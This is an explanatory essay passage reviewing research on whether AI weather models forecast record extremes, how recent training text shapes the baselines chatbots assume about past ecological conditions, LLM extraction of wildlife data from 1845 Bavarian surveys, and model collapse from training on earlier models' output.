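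One candidate is that HRES forecasts heat records too often. A test that looks only at days when a record occurred will reward this, because it ignores the false alarms on other days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran a second test on the days when a model forecast a record, which HRES also won. But in October 2026 Zhongwei Zhang, who had led the original study, was a co-author of a paper that found the choice of score decisive. For *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu and Microsoft's Aurora on forecasts for 2022. These are their counts for heat records:

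| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES came out best when only the days with records were scored, as in the original study. On a score that also counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city that wants to open cooling centres before every dangerous day might prefer HRES, while one that fears false alarms will make people ignore its warnings might prefer Aurora. Over-forecasting can't fully explain HRES's lead on record days, though, since HRES forecast about the right number of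 cold and wind records.

The comparison also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Zhang and colleagues mostly checked the AI models against ERA5, which the models were trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which shares its physics. This is standard practice, and HRES also did better when they checked every model against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for two-day forecasts in 2020, on a coarser grid. On the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when checked against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset. The evidence that AI models do worse than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

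In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues compared how much information different models' forecasts carry, leaving aside systematic error. They converted each single forecast for 2020 into a range of probabilities, using a statistical method that learns what usually happened when a model forecast a given value, and scored only the part of the range beyond an extreme threshold. GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, including at thresholds set by past records. But the method learned its corrections from the same year that it scored, so the result shows how good the forecasts could be after an ideal correction that nobody could have made at the time.

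### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the single-average problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes from which users can calculate probabilities. Traditional services do the same by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast called WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested the ensembles on heat over land in 2022, again defining records by ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017.

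The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. On records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its July record in 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics-based forecast, even those made 12 hours ahead.

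A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019, cut its misses to between 9% and 16%. Much of the ensemble's trouble with records therefore came from forecasts that were too cool and overconfident, which can be corrected. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier scores by 14%, but they were still worse than those of the AI models.

These results also depend on the dataset used to check the forecasts. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When checked against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. Wessel and colleagues also checked forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 improved the score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and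 a half days. Even so, about half of the station records exceeded every forecast in its ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a harder test. They took heat and cold records from 1979 to 2021 and raised the thresholds beyond them in steps scaled to the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme. They scored forecasts on both the probability and the size of a record, counting false alarms. Four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at every range from two to ten days. Two days ahead, the improvement for heat was 18% to 34% at the old record and 55% to 62% two steps beyond it.

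The larger figures are based on only 28 cases of heat that extreme, some of them probably from the same event. They also depend heavily on days when such heat did not occur. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement at the old record came from days when no record was set but the physics-based ensemble had given one too much probability. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it does not show that a model can predict unprecedented heat. For cold, the AI ensembles did better on the extreme days themselves. For wind, the results were mixed, and GenCast-mini, a smaller model, was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

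### What remains open about extrapolation

Wessel and colleagues say that AI models may still be limited in what they can do beyond their training data, but that such limits don't currently make the models' heat forecasts worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Van Velthoven and colleagues similarly claim to have refuted the idea that the models generally fail beyond local records, but they don't show that the models can handle conditions unlike any in their data.

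A local record may not be outside a model's training data, because these models learn from the whole globe. A temperature of 40 °C would be extraordinary in London, for example, but the models have seen it in places like Seville, where it is ordinary. Zhang and colleagues cite the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Some of the records in the study by Wessel and colleagues may also have been lower than temperatures in the model's training data, because the study defined records using data up to 2017, while the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a later starting point.

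A more direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data and compare the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues describe such an experiment with FourCastNet, which forecast tropical cyclones significantly better when its training data included the strongest storms. This suggests that leaving out extreme events can make forecasts worse, at least for this model and tropical cyclones. The team told Physics World that it is now running its records test on probabilistic models.

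This dispute doesn't settle whether AI models forecast winters that are too cold, because it is about rare events and Landsberg and Barnes measured a shift in the average. An AI model could forecast records better than a physics-based one and still be slightly too cold overall. The results of the better-performing ensembles do suggest that recent training data help. WeatherNext 2 forecast about as many heat records in 2022 as occurred, which a model with a strong cold bias would not do.

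### Updating the baseline

The remedy that takes the least computing is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of newer data. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on 2019 and 2020, and Google DeepMind fine-tuned its operational GraphCast on 2016 to 2021. Both had little bias in 2023, while Pangu, which Huawei had not fine-tuned, was too cold. This suggests that fine-tuning helps, but the models differ in many other ways, and Pangu was also too cold in 1955. A proper test would compare a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Fine-tuning also updates a model only to the climate of its newest data, and AIFS forecasts still drifted back towards the past climate when the model was run in the climate of 2049.

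Developers could prepare an AI weather model for a future climate by adding simulated weather from physics-based climate models to its training data. Landsberg and Barnes list this option, as do Zhang and colleagues. The simulations can supply any amount of plausible extreme weather, including heat beyond anything on record. But the AI model would also learn the simulations' mistakes, and nobody can check those against observations of a future climate.

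Another approach transforms the inputs so that their values are similar in warm and cold climates. Landsberg and Barnes call such inputs "climate invariant". For example, warm air can hold more water vapour, so the amount in the air rises as the climate warms, while relative humidity changes much less. A model given relative humidity will therefore encounter fewer unfamiliar values. This approach doesn't require predicting the future climate, but choosing the right quantities requires knowledge of physics, and some variables that affect temperature may have no suitable transformation.

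Rackow and colleagues suggest giving models more information about the ocean, sea ice and soil, which would directly address the Weddell Sea error. Other researchers combine neural networks with physical equations. These remedies complement each other, but regular fine-tuning alone could work well for a forecaster who only needs next week's weather.

Like the yearly retraining of a hospital model, fine-tuning corrects the forecast without showing how far the climate has moved. FourCastNet forecasts winters that are too cold, which roughly reflects the warming since its training years, and a copy fine-tuned on the latest winters should lose most of this error. The loss matters little to climate scientists, who have the temperature record and the weather services' fixed reference of 1961 to 1990, but it matters more to people who read forecasts, since they seem to judge the weather against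 only the last several years. They can't tell from an accurate forecast of 31 °C whether such a day was rare in 1990, but a weather service could print that comparison beside it.

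## Chatbots: what they have read about past conditions and what they advise

People can ask a chatbot whether today's heat would have been rare in 1990, how many salmon a river had in 1950, or what a healthy salmon river looks like. The last question gives no date, so the answer depends on which period's rivers the language model treats as normal.

Chatbots may well treat depleted rivers as normal. Most of a model's training text comes from the web, most web pages are recent, and people who write about a river usually describe its current condition. Because a model learns to predict text, it tends to reproduce the most common description. If most of the relevant pages describe rivers as they have been since 2005, a chatbot may call a river with few salmon healthy.

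A page written in 2015 can describe conditions in 1815. Training text includes histories, old surveys and conservation papers, some of them about shifting baselines, and these sources cover periods that no living person remembers. A language model therefore has information about the past to compare with the present, unlike the children Kahn interviewed in Houston.

Both arguments could be right, because a model can hold information about the past and still leave it out of an answer unless the user asks for it.

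### How recent the training text is

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. It dated a million randomly chosen pages by when the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, first recorded each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages were from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable share of the text was already 10 to 20 years old when collected.

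The archive's date is a rough guide to when a text was written. If a library uploaded a scan of an 1880 natural history in 2012, the page would count as text from 2012. The archive also had no record of about a third of the addresses in C4.

Among other collections, documents from the previous five years dominate the web collections RedPajama and OSCAR, while two collections of scientific papers, S2ORC and peS2o, include some text from before the internet, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three newer collections of pages gathered from 2013 onward, with end dates between 2022 and 2025. Their topics, vocabulary and sentence structure shifted over those years, and the difference between periods within one collection could be as large as the difference between two collections. Some shifts may reflect changes in which sites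 the crawler visited.

These studies measure how old the pages are, not which periods they describe. Testing the claim about depleted nature would require, for example, counting how many sentences about salmon describe rivers in 1900 and how many describe them in 2015.

### The year a model assumes

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested which year's facts a model gives when a question has no date. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored the models' answers against the correct ones for each year. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on text up to September 2022 but scored best against the 2019 answers. The researchers speculated that training text covers recent years less well, which makes sense because people go on writing about a year after it ends.

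A lag of three years matters little when a species has been declining for a century. The researchers' next experiment is more relevant because it tests whether models use what they have learned. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, choosing questions that the model already got right in some of its attempts. Its score on the 2022 answers to a separate set of questions rose by up to 62%, although those questions gave no year. When they fine-tuned it towards 2010 instead, its score on the 2010 answers rose to 2.8 times the original. The 5,000 examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, so Llama 2 must have already learned many of those answers but responded with facts from other years.

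A model can also be inconsistent about what year it is. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They first gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of a past-tense verb, such as "was", and a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". They repeated this for other years and took the first year in which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied present. In 13 models that developers had not yet adapted for conversation, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training text.

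The second measure was to ask the models for the current year. Before fine-tuning on example conversations, two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, although their training text ran to 2023. The year that appeared most often in that text was 2008 or 2010, depending on the training stage. Both models settled on 2023 only after fine-tuning.

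Developers often put today's date in the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 351 different years, using a small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned to read such a date. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs implied the right year only 1.7% of the time. The largest of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models tested always stated the right year, and its verbs implied the right year about half the time.

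The result concerns verb tense, so it is only indirect evidence about salmon, but it does suggest that telling a chatbot to answer as if it were 1950 might change the date in its answer more than its idea of an ordinary river. Asking directly about 1950 is a better way to get the facts, but people with shifted baselines are the least likely to ask, since they have no reason to suspect that the river was different.

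### Tests of ecological knowledge

The largest test of what models can report about wildlife, *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025), covers 21,955 species. It compared answers from five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with Red List assessments from 2022 and 2023. Web search was off, so the models had to rely on their training.

| Task | Average score | Detail |
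|---|---|---|
| Classify the species, by multiple choice | 94.9% | Almost all right |
| Name its threats | 46.4% | Full list exactly right in 0.2% of cases |
| Name the countries where it lives | 45.6% | About three-quarters of the countries named were wrong |
| Give its Red List category | 27.2% | About one category off on average |

Random guessing among the six main categories would score about 17%. GPT-4.1 did best on this task, at 42.8%.

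Uryu attributes the gap between classification and the other tasks to the models' architecture as well as to missing data. This claim about architecture may be too strong. Models did better on vertebrates than on invertebrates, as would be expected if their errors came partly from a lack of text about obscure species. The test also left out models designed for step-by-step reasoning, and developers have since released stronger models of every kind.

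The earlier benchmark, *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models beat simple baselines by about 20 percentage points when predicting whether a species was present in a place, but beat random guessing by only about 10 points when classifying threats. Their range maps were poor.

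Chatbots do better on general environmental knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Bridge the Gap in Environmental Knowledge?* (Smail, Santandreu Calonge and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a standard 30-point test covering subjects such as climate, ecology and consumption. Scores ranged from 22 for Llama 2 to 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the test is public and its questions may have been in some models' training data, the researchers added three short-answer questions of their own. The models did well on those too.

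None of these tests covers how abundant a species used to be. Even a perfect score on Red List categories would reveal little about a chatbot's knowledge of past abundance, because the Red List's main measure of decline covers the last ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A fish species that collapsed in 1900 and has held steady since can be listed as Least Concern.

The five models named an average of 1.7 threats per species that the Red List does not include, mostly generic ones. This fits the idea that answers follow the most common framing, but here that framing exaggerates the threats. Much of what people write about wildlife is about decline, so a model trained on it might describe a stable or recovering bird as disappearing, which is the opposite of treating depletion as normal.

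### Cautious advice

A chatbot's advice could reveal a lowered baseline even if its facts were right, because someone who thinks little has been lost will see little need for repair. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Hamish van der Ven describes research in which he and his colleagues asked four chatbots about nine environmental challenges. The chatbots tended to propose cautious, incremental solutions. The team compared older and newer chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that updates did not reduce the bias.

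The study appeared in 2024 and tested chatbots from 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones. The environmental group Earth Hero got similar answers in its informal check, *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* The chatbots it questioned named fossil fuels as the main cause of climate change and recommended renewable energy, efficiency and electric transport. They did not directly address the need to cut emissions by nearly half by 2030 to keep warming within 1.5 °C.

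The chatbots in these results do prefer incremental remedies, but a lowered baseline probably does not explain this, at least on climate. Most accounts of climate change measure warming from pre-industrial times, so that fixed reference is common in the training text. A chatbot can describe the whole problem correctly and still suggest small steps because governments, companies and newspapers mostly write about those. Preference training could add to this if raters dislike answers that sound extreme. The study provides no direct evidence for either explanation. Whether an incremental remedy counts as biased is also a matter of judgement, since a series of modest measures does solve some problems.

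A finding about restoration bears more directly on baselines. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* announced work by Urzedo and colleagues at the Australian research agency. Smail and colleagues report that the chatbot in that study overlooked restoration groups run by Indigenous people and local communities, and neglected ecosystems other than forest and plants other than trees. An adviser that assumes restoration means planting trees may recommend a forest for land that was grassland before people ploughed it. Counting trees would not reveal this error, because it concerns what kind of ecosystem was there. The groups that the chatbot left out may also have the longest memory of the land. Urzedo and colleagues recorded the chatbot's omissions but did not ask it what the land used to look like.

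### Getting baselines out of archives

Language models might help most with baselines by turning old written descriptions into data that ecologists can use. In 1845, the Bavarian Ministry of Finance asked 119 forestry offices how often 44 kinds of animal occurred in their districts. The foresters replied in their own words. One wrote that ducks covered the river in whole swarms, and another that a lynx very rarely crossed over from Tyrol. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) presents a method for turning such replies into numbers.

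Asking people or models to rate each reply on a scale gives inconsistent results, because raters differ over where "common" ends and "rare" begins. Best-worst scaling asks for comparisons instead. The researchers took 1,000 replies, leaving out those that reported an animal as absent, and arranged them in 2,000 sets of four so that each reply appeared in eight sets. For every set, a language model picked the reply that described the highest frequency and the one that described the lowest. Each reply then got a score:

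s = (times picked as highest − times picked as lowest) / times shown

The raw score s runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A reply picked as highest six times out of eight and never as lowest has s = 0.75, which becomes 0.88. A reply saying that roe deer lived in almost all parts of the forest got this score. The reply about the lynx from Tyrol scored 0.12.

Seven German-speaking postgraduates did part of the same task for comparison. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

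| Pair of judges | Average agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.43 |
| A person and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.41 |
| A person and Ministral-8B, a much smaller model | 0.32 |

The two larger models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though that was only moderately well.

The researchers then trained a separate program to predict a reply's score directly from its words, which would let them process thousands more cheaply. It explained 73% of the variation in GPT-4's scores, with an average error of 0.11. These figures measure how well the program imitates GPT-4, not how well it recovers the number of animals in 1845, for which Haider and colleagues had no reliable data. They compared its scores with labels a person had given to replies about four species, and the two matched fairly well. The program did poorly on the most abundant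 animals and could not represent extinct ones.

In another of their experiments, GPT-4 leaned towards the rare classes when asked to sort replies directly into seven classes from abundant to extinct. DeepSeek-V3 was more balanced. A bias like GPT-4's would make species in nineteenth-century Bavaria look rarer than the foresters reported, and so lower the baseline that the exercise was meant to recover.

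The foresters also had their own baselines. A man who had seen few otters in his career might call ten of them common, while his predecessor would have called ten rare. If researchers gave the 1845 questionnaire to Bavaria's foresters today, removed the dates, and had a model compare the old and new replies, the scores could be the same even after a large decline, provided both generations called whatever they were used to "common". The 1845 replies also don't show wildlife before any decline, because at least one office already reported that the wolf no longer occurred.

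Records with places and dates avoid some of these difficulties. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* reports a trial of OpenAI's Codex on documents about land vertebrates in the Philippines. Codex retrieved records with over 90% accuracy and saved more than 90% of the time human reviewers needed. It was less accurate with exact coordinates, but did better when the test allowed an error of 1 to 5 km. An error of that size would often be acceptable for a distribution model like the Swedish one, which used squares 5 km wide. Accuracy was very low for some groups of animals, so people would still have to check the results.

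The claim that AI can restore lost baselines is partly right, because models can make old records much easier to use where they exist. But ecologists who already study past conditions would benefit first. A few thousand recovered records would be a tiny addition to a model's training text and would probably not change what a chatbot tells someone who asks about a healthy river.

### Models trained only on old text

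Some researchers have trained models without any recent text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained only on text from 1800 to 1875. Its 136,302 training documents are mostly British, and 37% are parliamentary or legal papers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English written before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained on Polish text from before 1918, as well as Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends at different dates between 1913 and 1946.

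Modern information is hard to keep out of a model trained on historical text. Old documents can include modern introductions, and the example conversations that teach a model to answer questions would normally be modern too. Luo and colleagues filtered their documents by date and restricted the example answers to words found in historical sources. They also wrote a benchmark of 2,344 events to test what the model has learned and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff date.

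These models show that developers can deliberately set a model's baseline by choosing its training text. A model with an 1875 cutoff has no information about twentieth-century trawling, so it can't have learned to treat the seas of 2015 as normal. It will have learned the norms of the people who wrote its documents. More than a third of TimeCapsule's documents are official papers, so it may have no information about a forest that officials never discussed.

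None of the reported evaluations covers wildlife, so it is unknown whether these models describe it as more abundant than modern models do. Even if they did, their answers would not be evidence of past abundance, because the models produce plausible text in the style of the period and can invent details. The full title of the *TimeCapsule* paper calls this "generative hallucination" and proposes it as a way to make sense of history. An ecologist who wants to know how many salmon there were in 1870 should read the documents themselves. The models are more useful for finding out what a system trained on those documents treats as ordinary.

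### A test that would settle the matter

Papworth's two conditions, a real biological change and answers that agree with the biological data, can be applied to a chatbot with few alterations. The first step is to choose species with long census records, including some that have declined, some that have recovered and some that have stayed the same. Suppose censuses show that a bird has fallen from 100,000 breeding pairs in 1970 to 20,000 today. The researcher asks a model how many pairs there were in 1970, how many there are now, and what target a recovery plan should set. The question about the target gives no date, so the model has to supply its own idea of a good number. The answers could be read as follows:

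| Answer for 1970 | Answer for today | Suggested target | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | Near 100,000 | Uses the past level as a baseline |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | Near 20,000 | Holds the past figure but does not use it |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | Near 20,000 | Resembles amnesia |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | Near 100,000 | Stale baseline, which resembles change blindness |

Real answers will fall between these, so the researcher needs a measure:

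share = (target − present) / (past − present)

A target of 30,000 gives a share of 0.125, meaning the target is an eighth of the way from the present level to the past one. The researcher then repeats the question with a sentence stating that there were 100,000 pairs in 1970. If the target rises to 70,000, the share becomes 0.625, and the difference of 0.5 shows how much mentioning the past level changes the model's answer. A large number in the question might raise the answer by itself, so a control version should give the same figure for an unrelated species.

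The recovering species help distinguish a lowered baseline from a tendency to report decline by default. A model that takes the present as normal would set its targets close to present numbers whether a bird had declined or recovered. A model that reports decline by default would probably do so even where the census shows a stable or growing population, which would fail Papworth's second condition.

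A low target is not always a mistake, since the land that supported 100,000 pairs may now be a city. Researchers could compare the chatbots' answers with the estimates Jones collected from English reserve managers. They should run the questions with web search both on and off, because when a chatbot looks up the census, its answer depends on what its search engine can find.

Comparing versions is the hardest part, because later models also tend to be larger and may have trained on more text written by earlier models. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger Qwen models gave up-to-date answers more often than smaller ones, so a difference between versions could come from size alone. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) allows a cleaner comparison because its models differ only in their training text. It describes a separate small model for every year from 2011 to 2022, each trained on news and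 a reconstruction of Wikipedia as it stood at the end of that year.

These models are probably too weak to discuss recovery plans, but a researcher could measure the probability that each gives to "common" and to "rare" after the name of a bird, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did with verbs. The same method would work on the models trained only on old text, which would stand in for observers born much earlier. Eleven years is a short span for a slow decline, and Wikipedia already described the distant past in 2011. A researcher could also train two small models on the same text, but remove every passage about conditions before 1950 from one model's copy.

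No published study appears to have run this test or a similar one. The nearest results, from Llama 2, suggest that the second row of the table is the most likely outcome for well-known birds, since that model had learned facts from many years but tended to give those from one recent period. For a little-known beetle, the training text may contain no past figure. A first version of the test would not take much work, because Uryu has published the code for the Red List evaluation, and a researcher could add questions about the past wherever a census goes back far enough.

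## Models trained on the output of earlier models

The web pages that language models learn from now include text written by earlier language models. If each new model learned only from its predecessor's output, small errors would accumulate from one model to the next. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse".

### A bell curve that narrows

The effect appears even in models that don't involve language. For example, a researcher could take 100 measurements from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. The researcher would then draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and repeat the process with the new points.

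The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. Points always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (99/100) × old variance

After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. If the centre doesn't move, the share of values more than two of the original standard deviations from it falls from about one in 22 to about one in 1,000.

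Someone checking one round at a time would not notice the 1% loss of variance, because each curve describes its own 100 points well and the random error in a variance estimated from 100 points is about 14%.

A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs where the variance grew by chance pull the average up. The median run ends with about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias and keeps the average at its original value, but the median run still ends with only about 36%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this unbiased estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the rounds continue forever.

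### What language models lose

Shumailov and colleagues made the effect widely known by showing it in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each 64-token passage of that text and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate a dataset for the one after it, and so on.

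The researchers tested every generation of the model on the original human text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability. The model trained on real text scored 34, and training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the starting model continued with church architecture. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

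In theory, a model trained on an earlier model's output should lose rare material first. Something with a probability below one in a million will, on average, appear less than once in a million samples, and the next model can't learn what the sample left out. An experiment with language models fits this prediction only in part. Later models wrote more text that the original model would have given a high probability, but they also made strange errors that it would never have produced.

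The setup made a large decline in performance more likely, because OPT-125m is a very small model and the researchers generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it probably removed rare phrases by itself. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained ten generations of larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each on the output of the one before. They compared the process with experiments in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's output and passes on their own version. Irregular forms tend to drop out along such a chain. The language models also lost rare forms before common ones, in a pattern that closely matched data on people.

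Collapse could at first be mistaken for improvement. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose for three generations, to 0.47, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It fell even though the researchers started every generation from the same base model, which had been trained largely on human text. Keeping a random 70% of the generated passages did not prevent the fall, but it was prevented when a separate model selected the best 70% by testing whether a reader could recover their content.

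### Keeping the original data

In most of these experiments, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that older web data remains available when a new model comes out. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories and had each model write as many new stories as the original collection contained. The error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

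The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also trained models on a collection that grew just as fast but held only the latest model's stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

For linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. Suppose each round adds T data points with d input variables and random noise of variance σ², and let c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the error of the first model. After n rounds the expected errors are:

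replaced: c × n

accumulated: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6

The noise from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, and squaring the error reduces its effect to 1/i². These terms add up to a finite total. The table shows the error as a multiple of c:

| Rounds | Data replaced | Growing data, all from the latest model | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
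| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Even when models train on accumulated data, the error can end up 64% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a poorer final model than training on real data alone.

In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's stories. The experiment shows that later rounds need not damage a starting collection, but this collection never had the variety of human writing.

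An experiment with images of faces raises more concern about rare features. Accumulation slowed the rise in error, and the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to produce minor details such as glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs stayed in the training data.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for maximum likelihood under standard assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, if the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. The examples that show this are artificial, so they don't predict what will happen to commercial models.

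### How much of the web is AI-written

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. The accumulated column in the table shows a collapse if any increase in error counts as one, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

They judged catastrophic failure unlikely because developers keep old data, add more and filter it better. They expected models to lose some rare material, but could not say how much or how fast. Their review also found that work on accumulation had dealt with average error and had not established whether accumulation preserves rare material. Schaeffer worked on both papers, so the later one is not an independent check on the earlier one.

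In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

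In Gerstgrasser's experiment, the second model already trains on data that are half synthetic without collapsing, and today's web has a smaller synthetic share than that. If the latest rate continues, half of all pages would contain some AI text around the end of 2029. Neither the current share of such pages nor this projection gives the synthetic share of a training set, because a page with one AI-edited paragraph counts in full and developers don't train on the web as it stands.

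The AI text is also unevenly spread, appearing on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected. A developer could avoid some of it by favouring well-connected sites, but would then have less text from small sites, where local and unusual information may be more common.

### How far the parallel goes

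Replacing the data at each generation works like a moving baseline, because the standard for each model is the previous one. In the bell-curve example, the loss per round stays near 1% no matter how narrow the curve has become, much as the gap from a five-year average stays constant while a fish stock declines.

Keeping the original data works like a fixed reference because every later model still learns from the same dated evidence. If synthetic data keep accumulating, though, the originals make up only 1% of the total by round 100, and the reference is closer to an average of all years since the start. A set of human text that developers use only for testing is a fully fixed reference.

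A more basic problem with the parallel is that model collapse on its own does not meet Papworth's first condition for the syndrome, a real change in the environment, even though its generations are literal ones. When a fish stock shrinks, there are fewer fish in the sea, but when a model collapses, the world may not have changed at all. The model that wrote about jackrabbits instead of churches did so while the churches were still standing.

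This loss is easier to detect than a decline in fish stocks. Nobody can go back to count the fish of 1900, but a developer can test a new model on human text held out from training, as Shumailov's team did. Developers have to measure the error on rare material separately, because if it makes up 1% of the test and a model's error on it doubles, the average error rises by only about 1%.

AI text was almost absent from the web before 2022, so older snapshots can serve as a reference. Visokay and colleagues used them to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing. Shumailov and colleagues worry that the companies that collected data early will have a lasting advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the leading companies already hold such data, but see this as a reason to be less alarmed about model collapse. The advantage may be smaller for ordinary web pages, because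 Common Crawl's old snapshots are public.

An archive that ends in 2021 also becomes outdated, so developers will need newer human writing too, which is getting harder to identify.

### When people take up the phrasing

The loss could spread beyond models if people adopted the narrower language themselves. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, claim that English Wikipedia articles from Common Crawl have grown more uniform. They converted each article into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and found that the average similarity between articles from the same year rose from 2013 to 2025. They attribute the rise to language technology, including older translation software, and predict model collapse after 2035.

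The measurement can't support a prediction that models will fail around 2035. The researchers didn't identify which articles contained AI text, and each year's sample differed in size and content. On their fitted curve, similarity rises from 0.35 in 2013 to about 0.42 in 2025, and about 85% of that rise comes before 2022, when the web had almost no AI text. In 2035 the curve will have covered 90% of the distance to its ceiling of 0.44. Similarity would then be about 0.43, and the data contain no evidence that models fail at that level.

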